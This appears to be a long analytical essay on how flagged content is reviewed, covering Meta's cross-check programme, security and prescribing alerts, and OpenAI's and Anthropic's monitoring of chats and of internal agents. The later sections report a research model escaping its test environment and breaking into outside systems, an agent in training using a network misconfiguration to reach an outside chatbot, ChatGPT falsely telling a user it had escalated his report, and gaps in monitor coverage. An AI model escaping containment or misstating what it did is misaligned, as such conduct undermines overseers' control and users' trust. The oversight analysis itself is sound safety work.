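Meta told the Board that most views happen while a post is new, so a delay of several days can remove most of the value of a review. If, hypothetically, half of a post's remaining views came each day, removing it after five hours would prevent 87% of its total views, but removing it after five days would prevent only 3%. The Board describes a real case in which the harm came quickly. The footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent. Meta blamed a backlog for the delay in removing the video, which, according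 to The Guardian, stayed up for more than a day and was viewed by 56 million people or accounts on Facebook and Instagram. That figure may count some of them more than once.

These posts were also much riskier than the doubtful actions that flagging suits best, because a first check had already found a violation. Later reviewers reversed between 30% and 90% of those findings, depending on the period, so they judged that between 10% and 70% of the posts Meta left up had broken the rules. In the customer records example, holding becomes the better choice than flagging at a risk of 6.25%. Wrongly hiding a post does a different kind of harm from delaying an edit, but hiding the most dangerous posts until someone had reviewed them would have been easy to justify.

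### Who can close a case

At Meta, a listed user's post could go through as many as five reviews, including the first check. If any later reviewer found no violation, the process ended and the post stayed up.

This rule protects harmless posts very well, but each extra review makes a harmful post more likely to stay up. The table assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time about both kinds of post, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

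| Rule for removing a post | Harmful posts removed | Harmless posts kept |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 90% |
| Two reviewers must both find a violation | 81% | 99% |
| Four reviewers must all find a violation | 66% | 99.99% |
| Two out of three reviewers must find a violation | 97% | 97% |

Real reviewers tend to find the same cases difficult, so extra reviews would change the results less than this. An organisation that adds a second reviewer should still decide which kind of mistake that reviewer is meant to prevent. Meta chose to prevent wrongful removals of posts, and told the Board it did so partly because of a "perception of censorship".

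Meta judged cross-check mainly by how often reviewers reversed the first decision. That rate shows whether the programme is selecting doubtful posts, but a reversal can itself be a mistake. Meta gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones. To find out, it could have asked independent reviewers to judge a random sample of decisions from each system without telling them which system each decision came from.

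### Cases that expire unread

From 2021, Meta also used cross-check for posts by people who weren't on a list. Software picked out posts whose removal seemed likely to be a mistake or would have serious consequences. Reviewers had to handle listed users' posts first, and read these other posts only if they had time left.

If nobody reached one of these posts within two to four days, it left the queue and Meta applied the original penalty without another review. This rule prevented an endless backlog, but harmful posts could stay up while they were attracting most of their views, and harmless ones could be taken down because nobody had read them.

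Among the posts that expired, harmless ones were probably more common than harmful ones. Reviewers reversed about 80% of the decisions they checked in early 2022 and about 70% that spring. If 75% of the first decisions on expired posts were also wrong, then for every 1,000 that expired, Meta penalised 750 harmless posts and left 250 harmful ones up for several days. The true share of harmless posts may be lower, because reviewers read the highest-ranked posts first and the ranking takes into account how likely a mistake is. The Board's opinion doesn't include the share of posts that expired.

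### How Meta responded

The Board recommended that Meta hide or remove the most severe content while it awaits review, and stop running the programme with a backlog. Meta replied that it already removed some extremely severe content before the extra review. It agreed to set deadlines for decisions and clear the backlog. It also said it would explore an expiry rule for listed users' posts when volumes surge. Such a rule would stop a post from waiting 222 days, but it would settle some cases without further review.

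By mid-2023, Meta reported that it had cleared the backlog for listed users. According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, 90% of the cases that arose between January and June 2023 took 96% less time to resolve than cases from the previous six months. A 96% cut would turn five days into about five hours. The figure leaves out the other 10% of cases, which may have been the slowest and could include some of the most harmful posts.

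Meta had exempted some accounts from particular rules, with no further review. When it briefed the Board, it was applying about a thousand of these exemptions a day. It admitted that different teams had added exemptions to the same account without noticing their combined effect, and it later cut the list by 55%. Any organisation that lets staff exempt a user or an agent from a monitor could make the same mistake, so each exemption should have an owner and an end date.

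More recently, Meta has worked on extending cross-check to more users. Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, says that this included more investment in Dynamic Multi Review. This system sends some cases to several reviewers and follows the majority. In the table's example, majority rule catches more harmful posts than letting any one reviewer clear a post.

### Security alerts and the Target breach

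Intrusion detection software usually raises far more alerts than there are attacks. Many of the estimates of how many alerts go uninvestigated are weak evidence because they come from companies that sell tools for handling alerts. The estimates are also hard to compare. If one attack sets off 1,000 alerts and an analyst opens only one, 99.9% go unopened even though the analyst may have found the attack.

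In late 2013, attackers installed malware on the tills of Target, an American retailer, and stole the card details of tens of millions of customers. Target's security software had raised alerts about the intrusion. Press reports in 2014 said that the software could also have deleted the malware automatically, but that Target had switched this function off. Target said that its security team had looked at the activity and decided that it didn't need immediate follow-up. By that account, the team misjudged the activity, although people often cite the breach as an example of ignored alerts.

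A stricter rule for dismissing alerts might have corrected that judgment, but hiring more people to open them would not have. Suppose a full investigation costs $500, the breach would cost $10 million, and investigators would recognise four in five attacks early enough to prevent 90% of the harm. The investigation is then worthwhile even if only one in 14,400 such alerts is a real attack. An analyst who dismisses every alert with less than a 1% chance of being a real attack would be right more than 99% of the time but still lose the company a lot of money.

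### Prescribing alerts

Hospital software often warns a doctor who orders a drug that could interact badly with another. The doctor can usually override the warning. This delays the order by only a few seconds, and the doctor who placed it is also the one who reviews it.

Studies have repeatedly found that clinicians override most drug safety alerts. Some overrides are mistakes, but others are correct, such as when an alert warns about a combination of drugs the patient has taken safely for years. A hospital that wants to know how well its clinicians respond to alerts should have a pharmacist judge a sample of overrides, rather than count every override as a failure.

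Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger warning in a randomised trial published in 2010. It appeared when clinicians tried to combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic that can increase warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The warning was almost a hard stop, which clinicians could get past only in limited circumstances. They gave up the order much more often than clinicians in the comparison group, but the researchers ended the trial early because the warning had delayed treatment for some patients who needed one of the drugs.

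The researchers found the delays caused by holding orders because they tracked what happened to patients as well as how many orders were abandoned. The abandoned orders alone would have made the trial look like a complete success. Allowing and flagging the order might be a reasonable alternative for this drug interaction, because the danger usually develops over days and blood tests can detect it. A pharmacist who reviewed the order the same day could still arrange a test or suggest another antibiotic. Allowing and flagging would be a poor choice for a drug that could kill a patient with the first dose.

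### What carries over to AI oversight

Unopened cases are the easiest failure for AI companies to avoid. Investigators can't read 4.8 million suspicious activity reports a year very carefully, but a language model can read every flag for a small fraction of the cost of human review. A company should still report separately how many flags people opened, since the model may misjudge the same cases the monitor did.

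Late review could be a worse problem for AI than for social media. A harmful post spreads while it waits for review, but an agent can also take further actions that depend on the flagged one. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 1,800 actions in five hours and 43,200 in five days. Reviewers should therefore count the actions taken during the delay as well as the hours, and the agent should probably stop sooner when its later work depends on the flagged step.

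AI reviewers often have better evidence than a bank does. A bank may see only its own side of a payment, while a company that runs an agent can usually record every command and test what would have happened without a given command. But harm can be harder to notice. Fraud victims often realise that their money is gone, while an error that an agent quietly adds to a report may draw no complaints. Planted cases are therefore especially useful for measuring how well AI reviewers recognise harm.

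Feedback should be easier too, at least when one company runs the agent, the monitor and the review team. A company that sells a monitor to others is more like an American bank, because it raises flags and may never learn whether they were right. It could ask customers to report the verdict on each flag they review, perhaps in exchange for a discount. Without those verdicts, a seller that fears blame for a missed attack has the same reason as a bank to flag too much.

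Cross-check also shows how business interests can affect who gets the benefit of the doubt. Users could get onto its lists by bringing Meta enough advertising or other revenue. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users, but 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists. An AI company may similarly want to allow and flag a large customer's requests when it would block the same requests from anyone else. It can justify this if it has vetted the customer, but not by how much the customer spends. The company can test its policy by comparing how often reviewers find harm in similar requests from large and small customers. If the rates are the same, both should get the same verdict.

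## Whether AI companies review flagged conversations

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people read the most worrying conversations their monitors flag. Neither publishes how many conversations it flags, what share of them a person opens, or how long the review takes. Outsiders have to judge the process from the companies' descriptions of it, from cases that became public after a shooting or an arrest, and from one long-running failure that Anthropic found in its own systems.

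### How a conversation reaches a person

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible threats of violence in ChatGPT:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. The systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files.
2. Trained reviewers read the flagged conversation in context, including any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time.
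3. The reviewers dismiss the case, give it a lower priority, ban the user or escalate.
4. Staff investigate a limited number of escalated cases in more depth and rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
5. If the staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Banned users can appeal. If the software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may notify the parent but doesn't show them the conversation. In April 2026, it was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact to receive similar notices.

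Reviewing flagged conversations is a form of allow and flag, because the user can normally keep chatting until a reviewer acts. But the user may go on to cause the harm outside the chat, where it can't be undone by restoring a backup. How much of that harm can be prevented therefore depends on how soon somebody reaches the user and what the company is willing to do.

*Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two police referrals that show part of Anthropic's review process. In one, a Claude user claimed on a Friday afternoon in August 2026 to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local news site that he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had neither arrested nor charged him.

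Six weeks after the first case, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack the local sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she wrote that she had a new gun. According to her arrest report, Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, a team of people read them because of their severity, and the company reported them. Deputies arrested her on a felony charge. The sheriff said she had told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

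These cases confirm that some flags at Anthropic lead to human review and a serious response. They can't show what share of flags get reviewed, because flags that nobody opened wouldn't lead to police reports.

Anthropic called the San Francisco case "our safeguards process working as intended", but more than three and a half days passed between the message and the report. If someone who means such a threat is equally likely to act at any time in the following week, a report after three and a half days would come too late half the time. The delay could have come from a queue, a weekend or a careful investigation, and each would need a different remedy.

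### More conversations than a small team can read

OpenAI says that trained staff assess an account or conversation when its systems flag it. Taken literally, this means staff review everything the systems flag. But the investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center gives the impression of a tiny group that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. One reviewer, whom the article calls Sarah, felt as if her job was reading people's diaries.

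Both accounts could be accurate. OpenAI may count a conversation as flagged only after software has discarded most of the suspicious ones, or the team may read every flagged conversation, but often too late. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the number of conversations at each step. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* confirmed that "a small team" with the power to ban accounts reviewed the conversations of users who were planning to harm others.

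Even a large team couldn't read every conversation that might justify concern. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week and 0.07% show signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so those rates would mean about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Spending five minutes on each person in the first group would take about 100,000 hours a week, the work of about 2,500 full-time reviewers.

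Software therefore has to handle most of these conversations, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people in distress to crisis services. A small team of reviewers could still be enough if the software ranked the cases well and passed on only those where a person could help. A team that reads 1,000 conversations a day would see 7,000 of the 1.2 million each week, or about 0.6%, so its usefulness would depend almost entirely on the ranking.

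A monitor also has to look for the right problems. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress. The team could have reviewed every flagged conversation and still missed those in which ChatGPT was reinforcing a user's delusions, unless they were flagged for another reason.

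ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of one user, Allan Brooks, for nearly a month in 2025. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of his transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to him. The tools could therefore have raised an alarm, but the later analysis doesn't show whether they were running on his chats at the time.

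When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that his distress had automatically triggered a flag. Adler calls these false promises. They could do harm, since a user who believes the company already knows has less reason to contact it or look for help elsewhere.

Reports from users could make up for some of what the monitor misses, but only if someone reads them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested this with harmful answers from ChatGPT and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports are a small sample, and a company can act on a report without replying to it. Still, a person who never hears back can't tell whether their report led to a change or was never opened, and will probably be slower to send another.

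### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, shot and killed her mother and stepbrother, then killed five students and a teacher at a local school. She injured 27 other people before killing herself. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives the sequence of events at OpenAI, much of which The Wall Street Journal had revealed in the weeks after the shooting.

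Months before the attack, OpenAI flagged the shooter's ChatGPT logs for graphic descriptions of mass violence. Staff discussed whether to report her to local police, but the company's leaders decided against it and banned the account. OpenAI later admitted that she then opened a second one. A Mother Jones investigation found that she had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months.

The flag reached people long before the attack, and they recognised that the conversations were serious enough for a ban. The main failure was the response, which was too weak for the danger and didn't last.

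An effective ban still stops ChatGPT from helping the person further and shows them that they have crossed a line. But the person remains just as dangerous in every other way, and the company can no longer see what they are planning. If they open a new account that the company doesn't connect with the old one, the monitor treats them as a new user with no history of flags. Nobody can know whether a visit from the police would have prevented the attack, but the police could have looked into her circumstances, which OpenAI couldn't.

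OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since apologised publicly, and the company says it has strengthened its rules on referrals, according to Particle News' *OpenAI faces new scrutiny over missed police alerts*. In April OpenAI said its criteria were flexible because a user may be about to commit violence without telling ChatGPT the target, the means or the time. It also said it tries to ban a user's other accounts and detect new ones. Both points address weaknesses in how it handled this case, though OpenAI hasn't published how often banned users return.

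Particle News also mentions reports that OpenAI's staff urged the company to notify the police about violent conversations and that its leaders didn't always do so. If several people can each stop a referral, the company will report fewer people by mistake but miss more dangerous ones, just as Meta's series of reviews kept more harmful posts online. A company should decide in advance who makes the final decision, and record the reasons when that person overrules the reviewers.

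### What 200 police referrals mean

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome and no figure for an earlier quarter. OpenAI linked to two news stories as examples of referrals that had made a difference.

You can't tell from the number of referrals alone whether review is working. Suppose 400 cases in a quarter deserved a referral and a company made 200. Its reviewers might have opened every flag but recognised only half of the serious cases, in which case the company needs better training or criteria. Or they might have recognised every serious case they saw but opened only half of the flags, in which case it needs more reviewers. If only 50 cases had deserved a referral, at least 150 people would have been reported to the police for no good reason.

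The right number of police referrals depends partly on a moral judgment. Suppose a company considers an attack 10,000 times as bad as a needless police visit, and the police would prevent half of the attacks they hear about. A referral is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above one in 5,000. Close to that threshold, the police would visit nearly 5,000 harmless people for every one who would have attacked.

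OpenAI's standard of an "imminent and credible" risk presumably requires a probability much higher than one in 5,000. A wide range of cases don't meet that standard but are too worrying to dismiss. In these cases, a company could watch for new accounts, have a reviewer look again after a few days, or contact someone the user has chosen. These responses need less evidence because they do less harm to a person who turns out not to be dangerous.

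Legal pressure could push companies towards reporting too much. Families affected by the Tumbler Ridge shooting have filed 37 lawsuits against OpenAI, and British Columbia is suing it as well. These lawsuits make failing to refer a conversation to the police look much riskier than referring one needlessly. American banks face the same incentive with suspicious activity reports. Police forces can follow up two referrals a day across a large territory, but if every AI company sent them thousands, most referrals would probably get no more attention than the banks' reports do.

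OpenAI already reports child sexual exploitation on that larger scale. Its *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. The law requires these reports, and software can recognise known images by their digital fingerprints. There is no similar test for whether a violent paragraph is a plan, a joke or part of a novel.

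### Eleven months without a record

Anthropic's worst known failure of review happened before any reviewer could get involved. The company described it in its August 2026 Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers its models pose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the details.

Anthropic uses classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons, and it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. It also has people, many of them contractors hired by outside vendors, test its models and rate their answers on special platforms. Until April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the recording on these platforms, so no reviewer saw the flagged traffic.

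About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The vendors vetted them, but Anthropic says many vendors had no screening that could stop even the lower tier of attacker it plans for. It also admits that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance in red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to provoke dangerous answers.

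To find what it had missed, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything people had written on the platforms during those months for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Origin of the transcripts | Marked high risk | Read by staff in the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
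| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

That conclusion is plausible, and it is strongest for the 62 transcripts with no obvious explanation, since people read all of them. It is weaker for the red-teaming, because finding nothing in 30 of the 378 transcripts means that up to about 35 could still be bad, at the usual 95% confidence level. Red-teaming was also the best cover for a malicious contractor, as Anthropic's remark about hiring implies, because the job involves asking dangerous questions. Reading the other 348 transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken 58 hours, a small effort to close the most worrying gap in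 the evidence.

The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 recognised. Anthropic could estimate this by planting known examples in the data before a scan. If the scan had found a real attacker, Anthropic could have alerted the authorities, but it couldn't have taken back information it had given out up to 11 months earlier.

Turning off the blocking made sense for some of this work, since a red-teamer can't test a model's answers if a classifier blocks them. But the setting changed the verdict from block to allow, when it could have changed it to allow and flag. Flags matter more when an organisation turns off blocking, because they are the only protection left, so one switch should never control both blocking and flagging.

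Counting the flags would also have exposed the problem. If the classifiers had flagged just one exchange in a million, these platforms would have produced about 133 flags over the 11 months, so a total of zero was practically impossible unless something had broken. Companies can set an alarm for any product or group of users that stops producing flags. They can also send a known harmful request through each route every day to check that it reaches the queue.

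Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and that report didn't consider these platforms as a source of risk. The company now says its models posed a low risk in February, rather than the "very low" risk it originally reported. It also believes the discovery makes it more likely that there are other, similar problems.

A second incident on the same platforms supports that belief. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models they used included Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable, without the biological classifiers that block requests. Anthropic learned about the access from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks, and ended it within 90 minutes.

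Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, since outsiders would probably never have found out about the missing records. Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the document made him slightly more positive about the company, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an external review of these reports but hasn't yet done so, and he recommends that it request one next time. An outside reviewer could read the remaining red-teaming transcripts.

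### Figures that would show whether review works

OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. It has promised anonymised examples and relevant data. The table lists the figures that would be most useful and what OpenAI has published so far.

| Figure | What it would reveal | Published by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
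| Conversations flagged, by product and type of danger | Whether the monitor is running everywhere and what it looks for | No |
| Share of flags that a person opens | The review rate | No |
| Time from flag to decision | How much harm a reviewer could still prevent | No |
| Police referrals, with outcomes | How often OpenAI uses its strongest response, and whether it was right to | Over 200 in the third quarter of 2026, without outcomes |

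An average review time would hide the cases that matter most. If 95 of every 100 flags get a decision in an hour and the other five wait four days, the average is under six hours. A company should publish how long it takes to decide 95% and 99% of its most severe cases, and count flags that expire unread in those figures.

None of these figures measures how well the reviewers judge what they read. To measure that, a company could have its staff write realistic threats from test accounts and count how many lead to the right response. If the reviewers caught 80 out of 100 such cases, their true rate would probably lie between about 71% and 87%. The company could also use the test to measure how long cases waited and whether any were lost on the way to reviewers, as happened on Anthropic's platforms. It would need a way to keep test cases from reaching the police.

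Brinsa's main complaint about Anthropic is that its policies cover what the company may do with a conversation but not who decides, how fast, by what standard, or what happens to cases that don't meet it. Companies have a fair reason to keep some of this private, since people could use a precise threshold to work out what to avoid writing. The number of flags and the time to review would be of little use to an attacker.

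### Privacy and wider human reading

People tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else, and many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it scans conversations and may report threats to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the reaction, and Briefly's piece of the same title collects some of the objections. A hoaxer could impersonate someone and write threats so that armed police raid that person's home. Police who aren't trained to calm a mental health crisis can also make it much worse, and earlier that year officers had killed a man who was having one.

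Better review would partly answer these objections to calling the police on thin evidence. A reviewer who reads the whole conversation is more likely than a classifier to notice that an account has changed hands or that a threat comes from a short story. Reviewers can also tell the police that someone seems to be ill, which may affect whom the police send.

The objection to strangers reading private conversations is harder to answer, because it gets stronger with more review. If reviewers read 100,000 conversations in a quarter and referred 200 users to the police, one in 500 conversations would have led to a referral. Some of the others would justify a ban or an offer of help, but many would come from people who had only written something dark. If these people come to expect that someone will read their conversations, some will stop confiding in the chatbot, and the company will lose the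 chance to direct them to help.

Yet OpenAI already lets many people read chats for another purpose. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors do this work. Reading a sample of prompts to improve a product takes less training than deciding whether to send the police to someone's home. But if OpenAI accepts this loss of privacy for better answers, it can't easily cite privacy as its reason for keeping the safety team tiny.

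Companies can reduce the conflict by having software read many conversations and people read only a few. In Anthropic's scan, a model read what people had written in 133 million exchanges, and staff then opened 92 transcripts. Customers have a stronger claim to privacy than contractors who are paid to produce such conversations, and some customers will object to automated scanning too. But a model can dismiss a false alarm without anyone learning what the user wrote. OpenAI also limits what its reviewers can see and requires them to work in secure systems and maintain confidentiality.

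A company can hire more reviewers without having people read more conversations. If a team of 10 opens 500 flags a day and takes three days to reach them, a team of 20 could open the same 500 within hours and spend twice as long on each. Users would give up no more privacy, and reviewers would make decisions about people in danger while those decisions could still help.

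## Whether AI companies review what their own agents did

AI companies use agents heavily themselves. Anthropic's staff give Claude coding and research tasks that can take hours or days, and OpenAI's staff use agents that can reach the company's source code and internal messages. Both companies allow most of this work and review it afterward, using other models to read the records and pass the most serious cases to staff.

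### How Anthropic reads the records

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes the process:

1. The agent does its work, and Anthropic keeps a record of its actions and written reasoning.
2. Claude Opus 4.6, an older and weaker model, reads the agent's output. A second Opus 4.6 monitor reads the prompts too, for everything the first one flags and for a sample of other work.
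3. Further automated stages discard common false alarms and summarise what is left.
4. Researchers read about 50 records a week and escalate them if necessary.

For most staff, the first monitor reads all output that includes the model's reasoning and comes from the most common agent tools. The second samples a quarter of the actions from those tools. Because a prompt usually contains the session so far, sampling one action usually lets the monitor read the earlier ones too. If Anthropic samples each action independently, the monitor has a 94% chance of sampling at least one of ten actions. Coverage falls to 0.2% for other internal traffic that appears to involve tools.

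The process doesn't cover most evaluations, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Training has separate monitors, but Anthropic says they may not reliably catch rare incidents. The company logs all reinforcement learning runs and most evaluations so that staff can investigate them later.

### Flags that never reach a researcher

The second monitor flags about 1% of the traffic it reads, and the next stage discards 95% of those flags. That would leave 50 flags from 100,000 records, or 500 from a million, but only about 30 summaries a week from this monitor reach a researcher. That number seems to reflect how much the researchers can read rather than how much went wrong.

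Anthropic tested the later stages by mixing five transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise into a day of real traffic. Four reached the researchers' list, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Anthropic regularly changes the filters without measuring how each change affects recall.

Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The monitor correctly flagged both incidents, but the review process failed to bring either one to a researcher, probably because its later filters concentrate on catastrophic risks. Anthropic says it would have liked to see them. These were good cases for allowing and flagging, since a deleted job can often be run again.

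When researchers find something strange, they report it on Anthropic's internal Slack. Staff then decide how much effort to spend on it. They may reverse the action, search for similar ones, improve the monitor or change how the company trains its models. They are less likely to investigate a rare failure that has no clear way of leading to a major incident. Anthropic hasn't evaluated how well these investigations work, and its description of them includes no deadline for reading a flag or acting on it.

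### Anthropic's estimate of its own monitoring

Anthropic's best guess is that the monitors catch a high share of most kinds of serious misbehaviour by coding agents. The exception is deliberate underperformance, which is hard to distinguish from an honest failure. Anthropic also argues that a model that misbehaves once will probably do so again, giving the monitors another chance to catch it.

Its argument for this last point is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to misbehave and takes each one with probability p. The chance that it misbehaves exactly once is

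n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1).

The chance that the model misbehaves exactly once is highest when p is 1/n, where it is about 37% for large n. Anthropic concludes that the model is more likely than not to misbehave either never or at least twice. But the remaining 63% includes a 37% chance that it never misbehaves, which gives the monitors nothing to find. Among models that misbehave at all, about 58% would do so only once.

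Anthropic therefore needs separate evidence that a model willing to misbehave would do so often. If such models averaged three attempts each, 84% of those that tried at all would try at least twice. A monitor that catches 70% of single attempts would catch at least one of two attempts 91% of the time, if its misses were unrelated.

Anthropic calls this monitoring "a significant layer of defense against the threats that we can recover from". Those threats don't include harm that can't be undone, such as a copied model or a leaked secret.

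### Checks that come before the action

Anthropic relies more on checks that block actions when it can't reverse the harm they might cause. A second employee must approve access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and limits on outgoing traffic make copying the weights slower and easier to notice. People review most of the important code used to develop models before it enters the shared codebase. A Claude model also checks proposed changes for security flaws and for effects that don't match their stated purpose.

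Anthropic's most autonomous internal agents work either in a sandbox or under auto mode's classifier. As of April, Anthropic had tested neither safeguard against the main risks in its report, and thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them. It expected them to reduce the risk only slightly, partly by making misbehaviour harder to carry out unnoticed. The blocking checks and the later monitoring therefore depend on each other.

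OpenAI also checks some work in advance by normally requiring staff who use Codex to keep its reviewing agent on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to document its safety evidence before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. This requirement can stop a dangerous run from continuing, but it can't determine whether an individual action within the run is harmful.

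### OpenAI's deadlines

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company finds and investigates safety incidents, but its section on incidents sets no time limits for the internal steps. OpenAI adopted some time limits after an incident in July 2026, when a research model escaped an isolated test environment. The model broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the time, OpenAI's monitoring didn't cover every training run or other use of models with tools.

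Another model, which OpenAI trained for long tasks, also misbehaved during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring access for a limited group. Reading a whole run can reveal harm in a series of steps that each look harmless.

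In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. If the activity probably breaches a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended the monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools.

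The second deadline matters more than the first. In most of the review systems described so far, a flagged action stands until someone finds a problem, but here the teams pause a job unless they can dismiss the alert in time. If one alert in 20 were real, they would pause up to 19 harmless jobs for each harmful one, and fewer if they dismissed some of the false alarms in time. This could still be worthwhile, because pausing a training job usually delays it without losing finished work.

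OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response. These layers rely partly on the model's written reasoning, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research from Anthropic and elsewhere showing that this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning. OpenAI's monitors also read the model's actions.

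### Stopping a job within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision by staff or software to stop a job. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks the job's status and rejects the request. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

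If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, frontier research jobs stop receiving model output until it recovers, so disabling the system can't keep an agent running. Researchers don't have to add a stop function to their own programs for this to work. But only the model's output stops. A program the agent has already started may keep running, and someone still has to repair any damage.

The 35 seconds begin when the order to stop arrives, and much more time can pass before that. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a case from September in which an agent in training used a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began looking into it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours.

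Under the August rule, an alert like this should presumably have led to a pause within about 50 minutes. Most of the delay came after a person had started looking, so faster detection would have made little difference. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added two independent barriers to the network. It now also stops a job automatically, without a person having to decide, if its monitors detect that the model has reached the internet. The facts in such a case are fairly clear, and a mistaken stop does little damage.

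### What can still be limited after each delay

How much these delays matter depends on the harm. The table compares three kinds of harm and assumes that staff could at first prevent or repair 90% of each. At the invented rates used here, that share then halves every 30 minutes for an attack on an outside computer system, every 12 hours for damage to shared records, and every 30 days for a flaw in internal code.

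| Time until someone acts | Example | Attack on an outside system | Damaged records | Flaw in code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | A Control Room halt ordered at once | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| About 1 hour | OpenAI's two August limits, then a halt | 22% | 85% | 90% |
| 2.5 hours | OpenAI's September case | 3% | 78% | 90% |
| 1 week | A flag that waits for a weekly review | Under 1% | Under 1% | 77% |
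| 7 months | An incident that Anthropic found in August | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

The first 30 minutes of the one-hour figure start only when OpenAI's monitors surface the activity, so the figure leaves out any time before that. Even an hour is too long to prevent most of the harm from an attack on an outside system, so the company needs barriers in place before an attack and a way to halt the activity without holding a meeting.

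Speed matters much less for a flaw in code that nobody has used yet. Under these assumptions, a team that recognises 82% of such flaws after a week prevents as much harm as one that recognises 70% within an hour. Anthropic's slower, more selective review could therefore suit these flaws, provided they reach the researchers.

### The search through 481 million transcripts

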